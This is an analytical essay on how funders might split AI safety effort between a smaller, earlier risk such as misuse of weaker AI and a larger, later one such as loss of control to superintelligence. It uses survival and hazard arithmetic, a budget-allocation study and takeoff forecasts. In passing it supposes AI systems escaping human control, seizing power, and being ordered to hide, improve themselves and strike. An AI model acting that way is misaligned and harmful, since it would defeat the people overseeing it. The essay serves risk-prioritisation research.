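# Dividing AI safety effort between an earlier, smaller risk and the larger risk that follows it

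## What has to be decided, and how the two risks are measured

Some AI dangers come in sequence, and humanity faces the later one only if it survives the earlier one. For instance, people might do catastrophic harm with AI systems that are powerful but still obey their users. If they do not, development continues, and a later generation of systems might escape human control. Both dangers are existential risks, meaning that they could end in human extinction or in humanity permanently losing power over its own future. Below, the *first stage* is the earlier, smaller risk, and the *second stage* is the later, larger one.

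Anyone who wants to lower the total danger has to divide a fixed resource between the two stages, such as a foundation's budget, the time of a dozen researchers, or perhaps a year of delay that a government can impose. One common argument is that the second stage is far more dangerous and should get most of the effort. An opposing argument is that nobody reaches the second stage without surviving the first, so the first has priority whatever the size of its risk.

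Both arguments start from a true premise. Work on the second stage is wasted if the first stage destroys the world. But if the first risk is 10 percent, that lowers the work's expected value by only a tenth, which is hardly a reason to drop it. And a world saved from the first risk may well perish in the second stage. How to divide the effort therefore depends on the sizes of both risks.

Failing the first stage here means an outcome that leaves nothing for the second stage to put at risk. An AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would be a horror, but the world would still count as having passed the first stage, because the survivors would go on to face the second.

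### Three sequences

In one sequence, the earlier risk is that people misuse AI systems too weak to take over on their own. This risk is smaller because the systems are less capable, which probably limits how far the damage would reach. Misuse plausibly comes first because a head of state or the director of a large company already has power to build on, and so needs less AI capability than a system that starts with no power. If the world gets through this stage, research will continue and may eventually produce systems that could seize power without anyone ordering them to. Sceptics doubt that people could destroy civilisation with anything short of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in every field). If they are right, the earlier risk is very small.

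In another sequence, the earlier risk comes from roughly human-level systems and the later one from superintelligence. A system about as capable as a good human expert is less likely to escape control than a superintelligence, and can do less if it escapes. But developers may not stay at that level for long. *The Problem* argues that human-level systems would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, since computers that can do a task at all have generally gone on to do it far better than people. Getting through the first stage may also help developers handle the second. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a two-step plan in which developers create AI agents as trustworthy as the best people alive, then direct them to solve alignment for far stronger systems, which means making those systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

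Loss of control can also be the earlier risk, followed by the risk that people whose AI obeys them start a conflict or seize power. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* starts from the expectation that developers will mostly manage to make AI follow instructions. The first risk is therefore less probable, though its outcome would be no less final. Avoiding it leads to the second because obedient AI spreads to more and more owners, any of whom could order a system to hide, improve itself and strike. The essay compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players and a single round, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. It also notes that the nuclear powers have so far survived a similar standoff, though there are only nine of them.

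People who seize power with the help of AI appear at the beginning of one of these sequences and at the end of another. There is no contradiction in that. An ambitious general might act while AI is still too weak to act for itself, or might act later, once developers have made much stronger AI obedient. What is less secure is the claim about size. Someone who thinks loss of control very likely will find that the larger risk comes first in the last sequence, and the label "smaller" will not fit. (Whether success at one stage can make the next more dangerous, and not merely reachable, is a further question about dependence between the stages.)

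The first-stage systems are no longer hypothetical. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing the development of automated AI, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes regulations in response. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how far such research would speed up capabilities or pose severe risks.

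### Survival probability and cumulative hazard

The *survival probability* of a stage is the chance of getting through it, given that the world reaches it. It equals one minus the risk of that stage. Take a first stage with a risk of 10 percent and a second stage with a risk of 50 percent. These numbers are illustrative and the arithmetic on them is the author's own, but they serve as the base case throughout. The survival probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and the chance of surviving both stages is their product:

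0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 45 percent.

The total risk is 55 percent. Out of 100 worlds, 10 fail at the first stage, and the second stage destroys 45 of the remaining 90. Adding the two risks would give 60 percent, which is too high because the second risk applies only to the worlds that survive the first.

Readers can easily overlook the condition "given that the world reaches it" when they see a published estimate. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the chance of catastrophe through loss of control at 15 percent, conditional on somebody building artificial general intelligence by 2070. This condition excludes any world that misuse of weaker systems destroys first. If misuse destroyed one in ten of the worlds that would otherwise have built such a system by 2070, the share of all those worlds, including the destroyed ones, that had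 a loss-of-control catastrophe would be only 13.5 percent. The 15 percent estimate would still be correct, because it covers only the second stage.

Products are awkward to work with, especially when a stage is itself a run of many dangerous months. The remedy is to take logarithms. The *cumulative hazard* of a stage, H, is minus the natural logarithm of its survival probability, S:

H = −ln S, and so S = e^(−H).

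A stage can be divided into short periods, each with a small chance of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving the whole stage is the product of the chances of surviving each period. As the periods get shorter, this product approaches e^(−H), where H is the sum of the small chances of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how to regulate the pace of AI, Gan (2026) converts a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which adds up to 0.12, into a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent.

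For the base case the conversion looks like this.

| | Risk | Survival probability | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 10% | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Second stage, if reached | 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Both together | 55% | 0.45 | about 0.80 |

Unlike the risks, the hazards of the two stages can be added together. A small risk has nearly the same hazard as probability, but for a large risk the hazard is noticeably higher. That is why the second stage is five times as dangerous as the first in probability but 6.6 times as dangerous in hazard. A cumulative hazard can also exceed one, which a probability cannot. A 75 percent risk, for example, corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. Halving that hazard to 0.693 lowers the risk to 50 percent, and halving it again lowers the risk to about 29 percent. Anyone who assumes that halving the hazard halves the risk will therefore expect too much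 from work on very dangerous stages.

Gan's model can also be used to split a single dangerous period into two stages. The period runs between two milestones used by the AI Futures Project, from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan assumes that a quarter of the cumulative hazard falls in the lower half of the capability range and three quarters in the upper half, which the leading developer crosses in the last three months. Converting each part of the hazard back into a probability gives a risk of about 29 percent for the first stage and about 65 percent for the second. The three-to-one split is a choice of functional form rather than a finding about AI, though it agrees with the AI Futures Project's remark that the early part of the period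 might carry less risk.

The 75 percent is also an illustration rather than a measurement. The AI Futures Project offers it as an example and professes great uncertainty about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan (2026) states in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the numerical results come from risk judgements, not estimated probabilities. Other judgements are much lower. Gan's paper on risk ceilings cites a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. These people were not all answering the same question, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the highest figure is 15 times the lowest in probability and about 27 times in hazard. Nobody can observe a sample of worlds, so no experiment can narrow this range the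 way crash records narrow estimates of aircraft safety.

### State risk and step risk

Two kinds of risk depend on time differently. *State risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in some condition. Asteroid strikes are the usual example. A collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. *Step risk* comes with a change from one condition to another, however long the change takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the creation of the first superintelligence as an example and traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

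In that picture AI is a single spike of danger. After it the total stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a safe superintelligence can prevent all the others. *State vs. step risk* likewise calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. Gan's model is more mixed, and seems closer to how companies actually develop AI, with one model in use while they train the next. A model in use has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions, so state risk accrues with each month spent at a given level of capability. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, so step risk comes with each gain in capability. In the model's notation, where F is the level of capability,

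H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at level F, t′(F) is the number of months spent per unit of capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit gained. Only the state term contains time. (This version of the formula leaves out whatever safety research achieves along the way.)

Suppose that half of the base case's first-stage hazard of 0.105 is state risk and half is step risk, and that the stage takes twice as long as planned while nobody learns anything useful. The state half doubles and the step half stays the same, so the total hazard rises to 0.158 and the risk rises from 10 percent to 14.6 percent. If all of the hazard were step risk, the delay would change nothing. Extra time therefore helps only through what people do with it, and the effect of a delay depends heavily on the division between state and step risk, which nobody has measured either.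 Gan assumes an even split.

A "step" in this sense is not a "stage". Both stages can contain state risk and step risk, in different proportions.

### Successive risks and alternative scenarios

Much of the literature on dividing AI safety effort concerns a different uncertainty, whether transformative AI will come soon or late. *Broad Timelines* starts from the position that nobody knows, and considers what portfolio of work makes sense given that. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the two possibilities favour different work. Detailed plans built on techniques that are ready now look most valuable if AI comes soon. A robust AI safety community in China looks more valuable if AI comes late, partly because the community would take so long to build.

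The world will get either early AI or late AI, not both, so the overall probability of survival is the average of the two survival probabilities, weighted by how likely each kind of AI is. If the two were equally likely, with survival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, overall survival would be 70 percent, compared with 45 percent when the world has to survive both risks in sequence.

Planning for two risks depends on whether they are alternatives or stages in a sequence. If they are alternatives, preparing for one becomes less valuable as the other becomes more likely, and work on the one that never happens is wasted except where it also helps with the other. If they come in sequence, a better chance of surviving the first makes preparing for the second more valuable, because that preparation is more likely to be used. A funder who treats misuse and takeover as alternatives and asks which is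 more likely is asking the wrong question if the same world may have to survive both.

Real planning problems often contain both structures. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares several paths. On one, AI changes little until a sudden intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research and capabilities rise rapidly. On another, AI transforms the economy first, and by the time the explosion comes, society has had practice with autonomous systems or is in turmoil from mass unemployment. Only one path can happen, but on any path the changes come in order, and the early ones affect who holds power and what tools people have when the later ones arrive. A planner therefore multiplies the survival probabilities along each path, then averages over the paths.

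## Compare a unit of effort on the earlier risk with one on the later risk

The chance of surviving both stages is s1 × s2, where s1 and s2 are the probabilities of surviving the first and second stages. A funder does better to support work on whichever stage raises this product more for the same money. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that the two risks are independent and that work on one stage doesn't change the danger of the other.

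### What a percentage point is worth

If s1 and s2 are the chances of surviving each stage, a project that lowers the first risk by x raises overall survival from s1 × s2 to (s1 + x) × s2, a gain of x × s2. A project that lowers the second risk by the same amount gains x × s1. The gain from reducing one risk is therefore proportional to the chance of surviving the other. In the base case, with a first risk of 10 percent and a second risk of 50 percent, lowering the first risk by one percentage point raises overall survival by 0.5 points, and lowering the second by one point raises it by 0.9 points.

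In the same 100 worlds, cutting the first risk by one percentage point gets one more world through the first stage. That world has only an even chance of getting through the second, so the cut saves half a world on average. Cutting the second risk by one point saves 0.9 of a world on average, because only 90 worlds reach the second stage.

An evaluator who ignores the second stage when assessing a misuse project will credit the project with twice its real effect. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists this neglect of background risk among the errors that have made reducing existential risk look more valuable than it is.

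The comparison changes when a project can remove a whole risk. Removing the first risk raises overall survival from 45 to 50 percent, a gain of 5 points. Removing the second raises it from 45 to 90 percent, a gain of 45 points, which is nine times as much. If r1 and r2 are the two risks, removing the first gains r1 × s2 and removing the second gains r2 × s1, so the ratio of the two gains is

(r2 × s1) / (r1 × s2) = (r2 / s2) / (r1 / s1).

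The odds of catastrophe at each stage are the risk divided by the probability of surviving that stage. These odds are 1 to 9 at the first stage and 1 to 1 at the second, which gives the factor of nine. Cutting the second risk by a given fraction therefore raises the chance of surviving both stages nine times as much as cutting the first risk by the same fraction. For example, lowering the first risk from 10 to 9 percent raises that chance by half a percentage point, while lowering the second from 50 to 45 percent raises it by 4.5 points.

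When one risk is very high and the other very low, their odds differ by a much larger factor than their probabilities. With risks of 90 and 10 percent, the larger risk is nine times as probable, but the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, so removing the larger risk raises overall survival by 81 times as much as removing the smaller one. Survival starts at 9 percent and would be 10 percent without the smaller risk or 90 percent without the larger one.

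A small improvement in the odds of surviving one risk can also do more good than a large improvement in the odds of surviving the other. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, imagine two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent increases the chance of surviving both from 1.6 to 3.6 percent, while raising the 40 percent to 80 percent increases it only to 3.2 percent. In a forum post about the study, Elga refers readers to Appendix D of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) for the same effect.

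### Whether coming first gives a risk priority

The order of the stages does not affect this result, because overall survival is the product of the chances of surviving each stage. If the 50 percent risk came before the 10 percent risk, overall survival would still be 45 percent, and a one-point cut in either risk would raise it by as much as it does in the original order.

In the base case, the chance of failing at the first stage costs second-stage work a tenth of its value, but the chance of failing at the second stage costs first-stage work half. (Surviving the first stage also buys the years in between, which matter to whoever lives in them, but the product counts only the worlds that get through both stages.)

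Counting casualties by cause also overrates the earlier risk. Suppose two successive risks are each 90 percent. Out of 100 worlds, the first risk destroys 90 and the second destroys 9 of the remaining 10, so the first looks ten times as important. But removing either one raises survival from 1 percent to 10 percent. The second risk destroys only 9 worlds because only 10 reach it, and without the first risk it would destroy 90. In the base case, the casualties are 10 and 45, so the second risk looks four and a half times as important, although removing it raises survival nine times as much as removing the first.

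Advocates of tackling deliberate harm before alignment can make a fuller case that does not depend only on which risk comes first. They observe that AI improves in steps, and that each new capability begins with one research group and soon spreads to everybody. For instance, the developers of the image generator DALL-E stopped its users from making pornography and pictures of famous people, but when the openly available Stable Diffusion appeared, people promptly used it for both. The advocates infer that somebody will use a weaker system to do as much damage as it allows, long before any AI could take over by itself. An estimate such as the Future Fund's 15 percent for loss of control applies only if humanity survives that period. Since most safety funding goes to alignment, they conclude that more of it should go to preventing deliberate harm.

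The advocates may add that the overall chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is well below 5 percent, partly because misuse could end the world first. But to lower that chance from 15 percent to 5 on its own, misuse would have to end the world in two thirds of cases. Anyone who believes misuse is that dangerous should work on it, since removing a 67 percent risk would be worth about 11 times as much as removing a 15 percent one. But the reason would be the size of the risk, and it would apply equally if misuse came second. The advocates also expect solutions to misuse to make alignment easier, and they think a hard enough misuse problem might lead governments to restrict AI research, as they did with nuclear and biological weapons. Both effects would make the second stage safer, but they need a separate calculation because they make the later risk depend on what happens in the first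 stage.

Critics mostly dispute the size of the first risk, since they doubt that misuse of a weaker system could end civilisation. Defenders reply that someone will tell every new model to make itself superintelligent and then destroy humanity, and that a model with those instructions would become dangerous earlier than one with harmless instructions. That seems right, but the difference may be slight, in which case preventing such misuse would not give researchers much more time to work on alignment. A further, technical objection is that developers must be able to control what an AI system does at all before they can make it refuse a cunning criminal, and that control is a large part of the alignment problem.

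These objections don't refute the claim about funding. If alignment already has most of the money, the next million dollars may achieve more against misuse, even if misuse is the smaller risk. That depends on how quickly the returns to effort diminish.

### Diminishing returns

A *unit of effort*, in the worked examples, is the work that halves the cumulative hazard of the stage on which somebody spends it. A second unit halves what is left, and so on, so each unit achieves half as much as the one before. If a funder spends u1 units on the first stage and u2 on the second, the total hazard is

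H = 0.105 × 2^(−u1) + 0.693 × 2^(−u2),

and overall survival is e^(−H). This assumes equal tractability, meaning that halving the hazard costs the same at both stages.

The next bit of effort should always go to the stage with more hazard left, because the same proportional cut removes more hazard there. At first that is the second stage, where one unit raises overall survival from 45 to 64 percent, compared with 47 percent if it is spent on the first stage. A second unit should also go to the second stage, where the hazard is now 0.35, and so should part of a third, because two units leave the hazard there at 0.17. After about 2.7 units, the second stage's hazard falls to 0.105, the same as that of the untouched first stage. The funder should then divide any further effort evenly between the two stages.

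With four units, the best division is 0.64 to the first stage and 3.36 to the second. This gives the second stage about 2.7 units and splits the remaining 1.3 or so evenly between the two. Here is how it compares with simpler divisions.

| Division of four units | First-stage hazard left | Second-stage hazard left | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the first stage | 0.007 | 0.693 | 50% |
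| Two to each | 0.026 | 0.173 | 82% |
| All to the second stage | 0.105 | 0.043 | 86% |
| 0.64 to the first, 3.36 to the second | 0.068 | 0.068 | 87% |

Ignoring the earlier risk does about one percentage point worse than the best division of effort, while ignoring the later one does 37 points worse. A funder who accepts the base case therefore doesn't need to be precise about the split, as long as most of the effort goes to the larger risk.

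But that result depends on the second risk being 50 percent. If it were 15 percent, the second stage would have only about one and a half times the hazard of the first. The first 0.6 of a unit should then go to the second stage and the rest should be split evenly, so the best division of four units would be 1.7 for the first stage and 2.3 for the second. Splitting all four units evenly would do almost as well, with a 94 percent chance of survival, compared with 89 percent if everything went to the second stage. Someone who estimates the second risk at anywhere between 15 and 50 percent has good reason to put some effort into both.

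The best division also depends on the size of the budget. With only two units, both should go to the second stage, which gives a survival probability of 76 percent. With ten units, 3.6 should go to the first stage and 6.4 to the second, which gives a survival probability of about 98 percent. As a field grows, it should spread its effort more evenly, because it exhausts the most valuable work on the larger risk. Advice to concentrate on the second stage may therefore be sound when the field has a few dozen researchers but no longer apply when it has several thousand.

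The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the two risks are equally tractable. Work on misuse might be easier, since it can draw on long experience with weapons controls and computer security, or harder, since any one of millions of users could be the attacker. The first small slice of the budget should go to misuse, the earlier stage, only if effort there is at least about 6.6 times as effective as effort on the later stage, which is the ratio of the two hazards (0.693 to 0.105).

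Even if effort on the first stage were ten times as effective, that stage would not deserve a whole unit, because removing the first risk entirely lowers the total hazard by 0.105, while one unit on the second stage lowers it by 0.347. A funder with one unit should then spend about 0.15 of it on the first stage. That would remove almost two thirds of the first-stage hazard, and the rest of the money would do more good at the second stage.

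### If returns follow another curve

Nobody has measured how safety work reduces these hazards, and repeated halving is only a convenient guess. Elga and colleagues use a simpler curve, on which each dollar adds a fixed amount to a survival probability. They call that amount the *addressability* of the risk, and write the probability of surviving risk i as

s_i + a_i × v_i,

where a_i is the addressability and v_i the money spent. Their optimal rule is to look at the ratio of survival probability to addressability and spend first on whichever risk has the lowest ratio. Spending raises that risk's ratio until it matches the next lowest, and after that the two should share the money.

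With equal addressability in the base case, the second stage would get all the effort until its survival probability had risen from 50 to 90 percent. This is an even stronger case for concentrating on the larger risk, but a much smaller advantage in effectiveness would overturn it. The first dollar should go to the first stage once a dollar there removes 1.8 times (0.9 / 0.5) as many percentage points of risk as a dollar spent on the second.

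The thresholds of 1.8 and 6.6 describe the same situation in different units. One percentage point is a tenth of the first risk but only a fiftieth of the second, so taking a point off the first is a larger proportional reduction. When effort cuts both hazards by the same proportion, it removes about 3.7 times as many percentage points at the second stage, and each of those points is worth 1.8 times as much, which multiplies to 6.6. People who disagree about whether two risks are "equally tractable" should first check that they are using the same measure.

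Returns may also diminish faster than under repeated halving. Suppose the first unit halves a hazard, but two units only reduce it to a third of its original size, and three units to a quarter. The best division of four units is then 0.68 for the first stage and 3.32 for the second, very close to the earlier answer. With much larger budgets, the second stage still gets about 72 percent of the effort, because on this curve its hazard never falls far enough to justify an even split.

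A large risk deserves more effort only to the extent that effort can reduce it, and safety work may be unable to reduce some of the danger. If half of the second-stage hazard came from international politics, say, and technical research could reduce only the other half, the second stage would deserve 1.7 units before the first stage got any, down from 2.7. Of four units, the first stage would then get 1.1 and the second 2.9.

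The most awkward curve is one with a threshold. An alignment technique might need three units of work to cut the second-stage hazard to an eighth, and be useless until complete. A funder with two units should then spend both on the first stage, which would raise survival from 45 to 49 percent. A funder with three units should spend them all on the second stage, which would raise survival to 83 percent. Because a small difference in budget reverses the answer, a funder with two units might do better to look for a partner with one.

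On the halving curve, alignment's existing funding matters only because it has already lowered the hazard. If other people have put three units into the second stage and cut its hazard from 0.693 to 0.087, the next unit should go to the first stage. But if the 50 percent estimate already accounts for other people's work, 0.693 is the hazard that remains after that work, and the next unit should still go to the second stage. Discounting alignment again because it is well funded would count the same spending twice.

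On the curve with faster diminishing returns, past work also lowers the value of new effort, because the best ideas have already been used. The value of the next small amount of effort is the remaining hazard divided by one plus the number of units already used. If nobody had worked on the first stage (misuse), and the remaining hazards were those of the base case, the second stage (alignment) would need to have received about 5.6 units before additional effort did more good on misuse. So alignment's greater funding can justify turning to misuse, but only if the imbalance is large.

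### How people divide a budget in practice

Most people find this kind of decision difficult. Elga and colleagues asked members of the American public to imagine that they ran an organisation for reducing existential risk and had $100 million to spend. Each task gave the probability of three independent disasters and how much each probability would fall if the entire budget went towards preventing that disaster. Participants had to divide the money to minimise the chance that any of the three occurred.

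The researchers constructed 120 tasks whose best answers ranged from an even split to spending everything on one risk, and gave each participant six chosen at random. For the first experiment, in November 2023, they recruited 1,199 people through the online platform Prolific. Of these, 783 completed the experiment and passed an attention check hidden among the tasks.

Participants spread the money too evenly. The entropy of their allocations, which is higher for more even divisions, averaged 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the optimal allocations. They correctly gave more to risks that responded well to spending, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

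The researchers fitted a simple rule that gives survival probability and addressability separate weights. The weights fitted to participants' choices were 2.39 for addressability and 0.97 for survival probability, compared with 2.98 and 3.63 for the optimal answers. Participants therefore gave addressability about four fifths of its optimal weight, but survival probability only about a quarter. The simple rule also matched the average allocations better than the optimal solution did, with a correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.74.

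If people had misunderstood the goal and were maximising the sum of the survival probabilities, they should have put all their money on the most addressable risk, but they did not. Another possible explanation for their mistakes is that the wording made the calculation hard, so in January 2024 the researchers gave the same 120 tasks to new participants in two other versions. One described each project by how much it would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster, and 797 people completed it successfully. The other also gave the factor by which spending the whole budget would multiply that chance, which is nearly the answer to the problem, and 492 people completed it successfully.

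Neither version helped. The allocations in both correlated strongly with those in the first experiment, at 0.83 and 0.90, but their correlation with the optimal allocations was only 0.52. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59 percent failed the attention test in that version, compared with about a third in the others. Those who remained were probably not typical, which makes the result somewhat harder to interpret. Still, they were presumably the people who understood the task best, and they made the same mistake.

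It is less certain how far this applies to AI safety funders. The 2,072 participants were laypeople, the money was imaginary, and the disasters were abstract and had no order in time. The researchers recommend repeating the study with policymakers. They add that people may pay more attention to imminent risks regardless of their probability, which would push a real funder further towards the first stage. The optimal allocations also depend on linear returns, which the instructions stated but the researchers consider unrealistic in most situations. With diminishing returns, a fairly even division of a large budget may be sensible, as the example with ten units showed, and the habit of dividing evenly would reduce the chance of survival much less than it did in the study.

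The example accompanying the study uses risks of 98, 91 and 57 percent, which leave humanity less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving all three. A commenter on the forum post objected that real extinction risks are far smaller, and that when every risk is at most about 10 percent, you can simply add up the reductions. Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth only 10 percent more than the same increase in the second. If the first chance is 80 percent instead, the increase is worth about 24 percent more.

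This reply is correct, and it limits what we can conclude from the product. With a first risk of 10 percent and a second risk of 15 percent, a point off the second is worth only 6 percent more than a point off the first, compared with 80 percent more in the base case. Someone who thinks both AI risks are small can therefore ignore the multiplication and ask which project removes more percentage points per dollar, but someone who puts the second risk at 50 percent has to take the multiplication into account.

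### Why the cost of each risk cannot be judged separately

So far the budget has been fixed, but a government also has to decide how much to spend in total. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government that considers the risks one at a time and pays for every project whose benefits exceed its costs can make the wrong choices, even when every individual estimate is correct.

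They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would give up to avert it. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date, and each will halve consumption. Society would give up to 40 percent of its consumption, both today and at that date, to avert one of them. Averting either costs 35 percent. An analyst who considered each catastrophe separately would therefore recommend averting both.

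The best policy is to avert only one of the two catastrophes. On Martin and Pindyck's measure of welfare, where numbers closer to zero are better, averting neither gives −5, averting both gives −4.73, and averting one gives −4.62. Once society has given up 35 percent of its consumption to avert one catastrophe, each remaining unit of consumption is worth more to it. It would then give up only 33 percent of the remainder to avert the other, which is less than the 35 percent required. For the same reason, society would pay 40 percent of its consumption to avert either catastrophe alone, but only 60 percent to avert both.

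Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then deciding about the others can also lead to the wrong policy. Martin and Pindyck construct an example with three catastrophes, in which averting one offers a much greater benefit relative to its cost than averting either of the others. If society could avert only one, it should choose that one. Averting all three would be better still, but the best policy is to avert the other two and leave the first alone, which a planner who started with the first would miss.

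Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes leave survivors who are poorer, whereas the AI risks considered here leave nothing for a later stage to destroy. This difference reverses one of their results. In their two-catastrophe example, the presence of a second danger raises the share society would give up to avert the first from 33 to 40 percent, because people who expect to be poor value their remaining wealth more highly. This effect requires that people be sufficiently averse to risk. With two existential risks, the second lowers the value of averting the first, because the world that was saved may not last. Reducing the first risk by one percentage point would be worth a full point if there were no second stage, but is worth half a point in the base case.

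Removing the first risk alone raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points, and removing the second alone raises it by 45, but removing both raises it by 55. Work on the two risks is therefore complementary, and success on the second makes work on the first more valuable. If researchers brought the second risk down from 50 to 10 percent, cutting the first risk by one point would raise the chance of survival by 0.9 points instead of 0.5. A misuse project that a foundation turned down this year could therefore deserve funding after a breakthrough in alignment, even if nothing about misuse had changed.

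The costs may still limit how much a government should do. If a year of delay and a large research programme both reduce consumption, paying for one makes the other harder to afford, much as Martin and Pindyck describe. A government has to weigh this against the extra chance of survival from doing both, and a list of separate benefits and costs doesn't give it enough information to do so. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers several complete ways of dividing the money, each labelled with the overall risk that would remain. For the four units above, a foundation's board would see survival probabilities of 50, 82, 86 and 87 percent side by side and could choose among them without multiplying anything.

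## Divide the money between now and the interval between the two risks

So far, all effort has been available at once, but in practice some of the money arrives later. *Early money* here means resources spent before the world passes the first stage, and *later money* means resources spent during the *interval*, the time between passing the first stage and facing the second. Early money can be used against either risk, but later money can be used only against the second.

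If a foundation turns down an alignment project today, someone may still do the work during the interval, but a misuse project done then would be too late for the first risk. This is a better argument for working on the first risk than simply that it comes first, and its strength depends on how much funding will be available later.

### Two early units

Suppose a funder has two early units to spend in the base case. If the second stage follows the first immediately, there is no later money, and both units should go to the second stage, as before. The chance of surviving both stages is then 76 percent.

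Now suppose the field spends three more units during an interval between the two stages. All three have to go to the second stage, and on their own they cut its hazard from 0.693 to 0.087. The untouched first stage has a higher hazard, 0.105, so early money now removes more hazard there. The funder should spend 0.28 of a unit bringing the first-stage hazard down to 0.087, then divide the rest of the early money evenly between the stages. This gives 1.14 units to the first stage and 0.86 to the second, and a 91 percent chance of surviving both.

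Work in the interval may also be more productive than work today, since researchers will have better tools and know more about the systems they face. If the three later units are as effective as six units today, they cut the second-stage hazard to 0.011. Cutting the first-stage hazard to the same level would take 3.3 units. The funder has only two, so both should go to the first stage, which gives a 96 percent chance of survival.

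With L later units, the number of early units that should go to the first stage is

(L − 0.72) / 2,

as long as the answer lies between zero and two. The first stage gets nothing until later money exceeds 0.72 of a unit. After that, each additional later unit moves half an early unit from the second stage to the first, and once there are more than about 4.7 later units, the first stage should get all the early money.

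L includes later money from any source. A small foundation that expects governments to pay for alignment research once the danger is obvious should count that spending, even though the foundation will never control any of it.

### If nobody knows how long the interval will be

The funder has to commit the early units before finding out which of these cases is true. A useful way to compare plans is by their *regret*, which is how many percentage points a plan falls short of the best plan for the true case. The table gives the chance of surviving both stages, with the regret in brackets.

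| Plan for two early units | No interval | Three later units | Three later units, twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to the first stage | 49% (27.0) | 89% (1.6) | 96% (0) |
| One to each | 67% (8.6) | 91% (less than 0.1) | 94% (2.0) |
| Both to the second stage | 76% (0) | 88% (2.8) | 90% (6.6) |
| 0.6 to the first, 1.4 to the second | 72% (3.9) | 90% (0.6) | 93% (3.4) |

Spending everything on the first stage is the more dangerous of the two extreme plans, because it leaves a 50 percent risk untouched if there turns out to be no interval. Spending everything on the second stage leaves only a 10 percent risk untouched, and the regret never exceeds about 7.4 points, however much money arrives later.

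Putting roughly 0.6 of the two units on the first stage keeps the regret below 4 points in all three cases. No plan has a much smaller maximum regret, because moving money into or out of the first stage increases it. The even split is almost perfect if three later units arrive, but it loses nearly 9 points if none do.

Regret doesn't account for how probable each case is, which is a strength if nobody can estimate the interval and a weakness otherwise. Someone who thinks the three cases are equally likely and wants the highest average chance of survival should put about 0.4 of a unit on the first stage. Someone who considers only the first two cases should put nothing on it if the chance of having no interval is above 59 percent. So the argument for leaving alignment to later money requires being fairly confident that there will be an interval in which to spend it.

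### How long the interval may be

The most convenient figure for the interval is the AI Futures Project's 18 months from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If we assume the field can do two units of work a year, 18 months would provide the three later units. At the same rate, if the interval were less than about four months, there would be no reason to spend early money on the first stage. Eight months would justify spending 0.3 of a unit on it, a year 0.6, and anything over 28 months both units.

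However, those 18 months are the interval only if the first danger is over when they begin and the second arrives when they end. In the split of Gan's model described earlier, the first stage lasts for the first 15 months and the second follows immediately. On that reading there is hardly any interval, although the total period is just as long. A funder who uses someone else's estimate of how fast AI will improve therefore still has to decide where in that period the two dangers lie.

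Forecasters also disagree about the speed. Simulations in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) range from an intelligence explosion that takes a few months to one that stalls until developers get more computing power. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put a 30 percent chance on getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and 60 percent on under three years. His own run of the model gave 26 and 43 percent, but he raised both figures, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

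The AI Futures Project revised the model in August 2026 to allow for the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from better software. The change makes the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. But Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thinks that automated hardware research would make a takeoff of five years or more quite unlikely. He also allows for unforeseen bottlenecks by setting a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government could lengthen the interval by imposing a pause.

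On the forecasting site Metaculus, the user casens (2021) asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* how long it will take to get from a weak form of artificial general intelligence to the first superintelligence. In October 2025 the community's estimate was 32.6 months, from 332 forecasters, down from a median of 42 months in November 2024. The spread of the forecast matters more than its median. A few months before October 2025, when the median was 29.9 months, a quarter of the forecast lay below 8 months and another quarter above 10 years. At two units a year, a plan based on the lower quartile would put 0.3 of a unit on the first stage and one based on the median would put both units there, so forecasters who share the same community estimate could reasonably choose very different plans.

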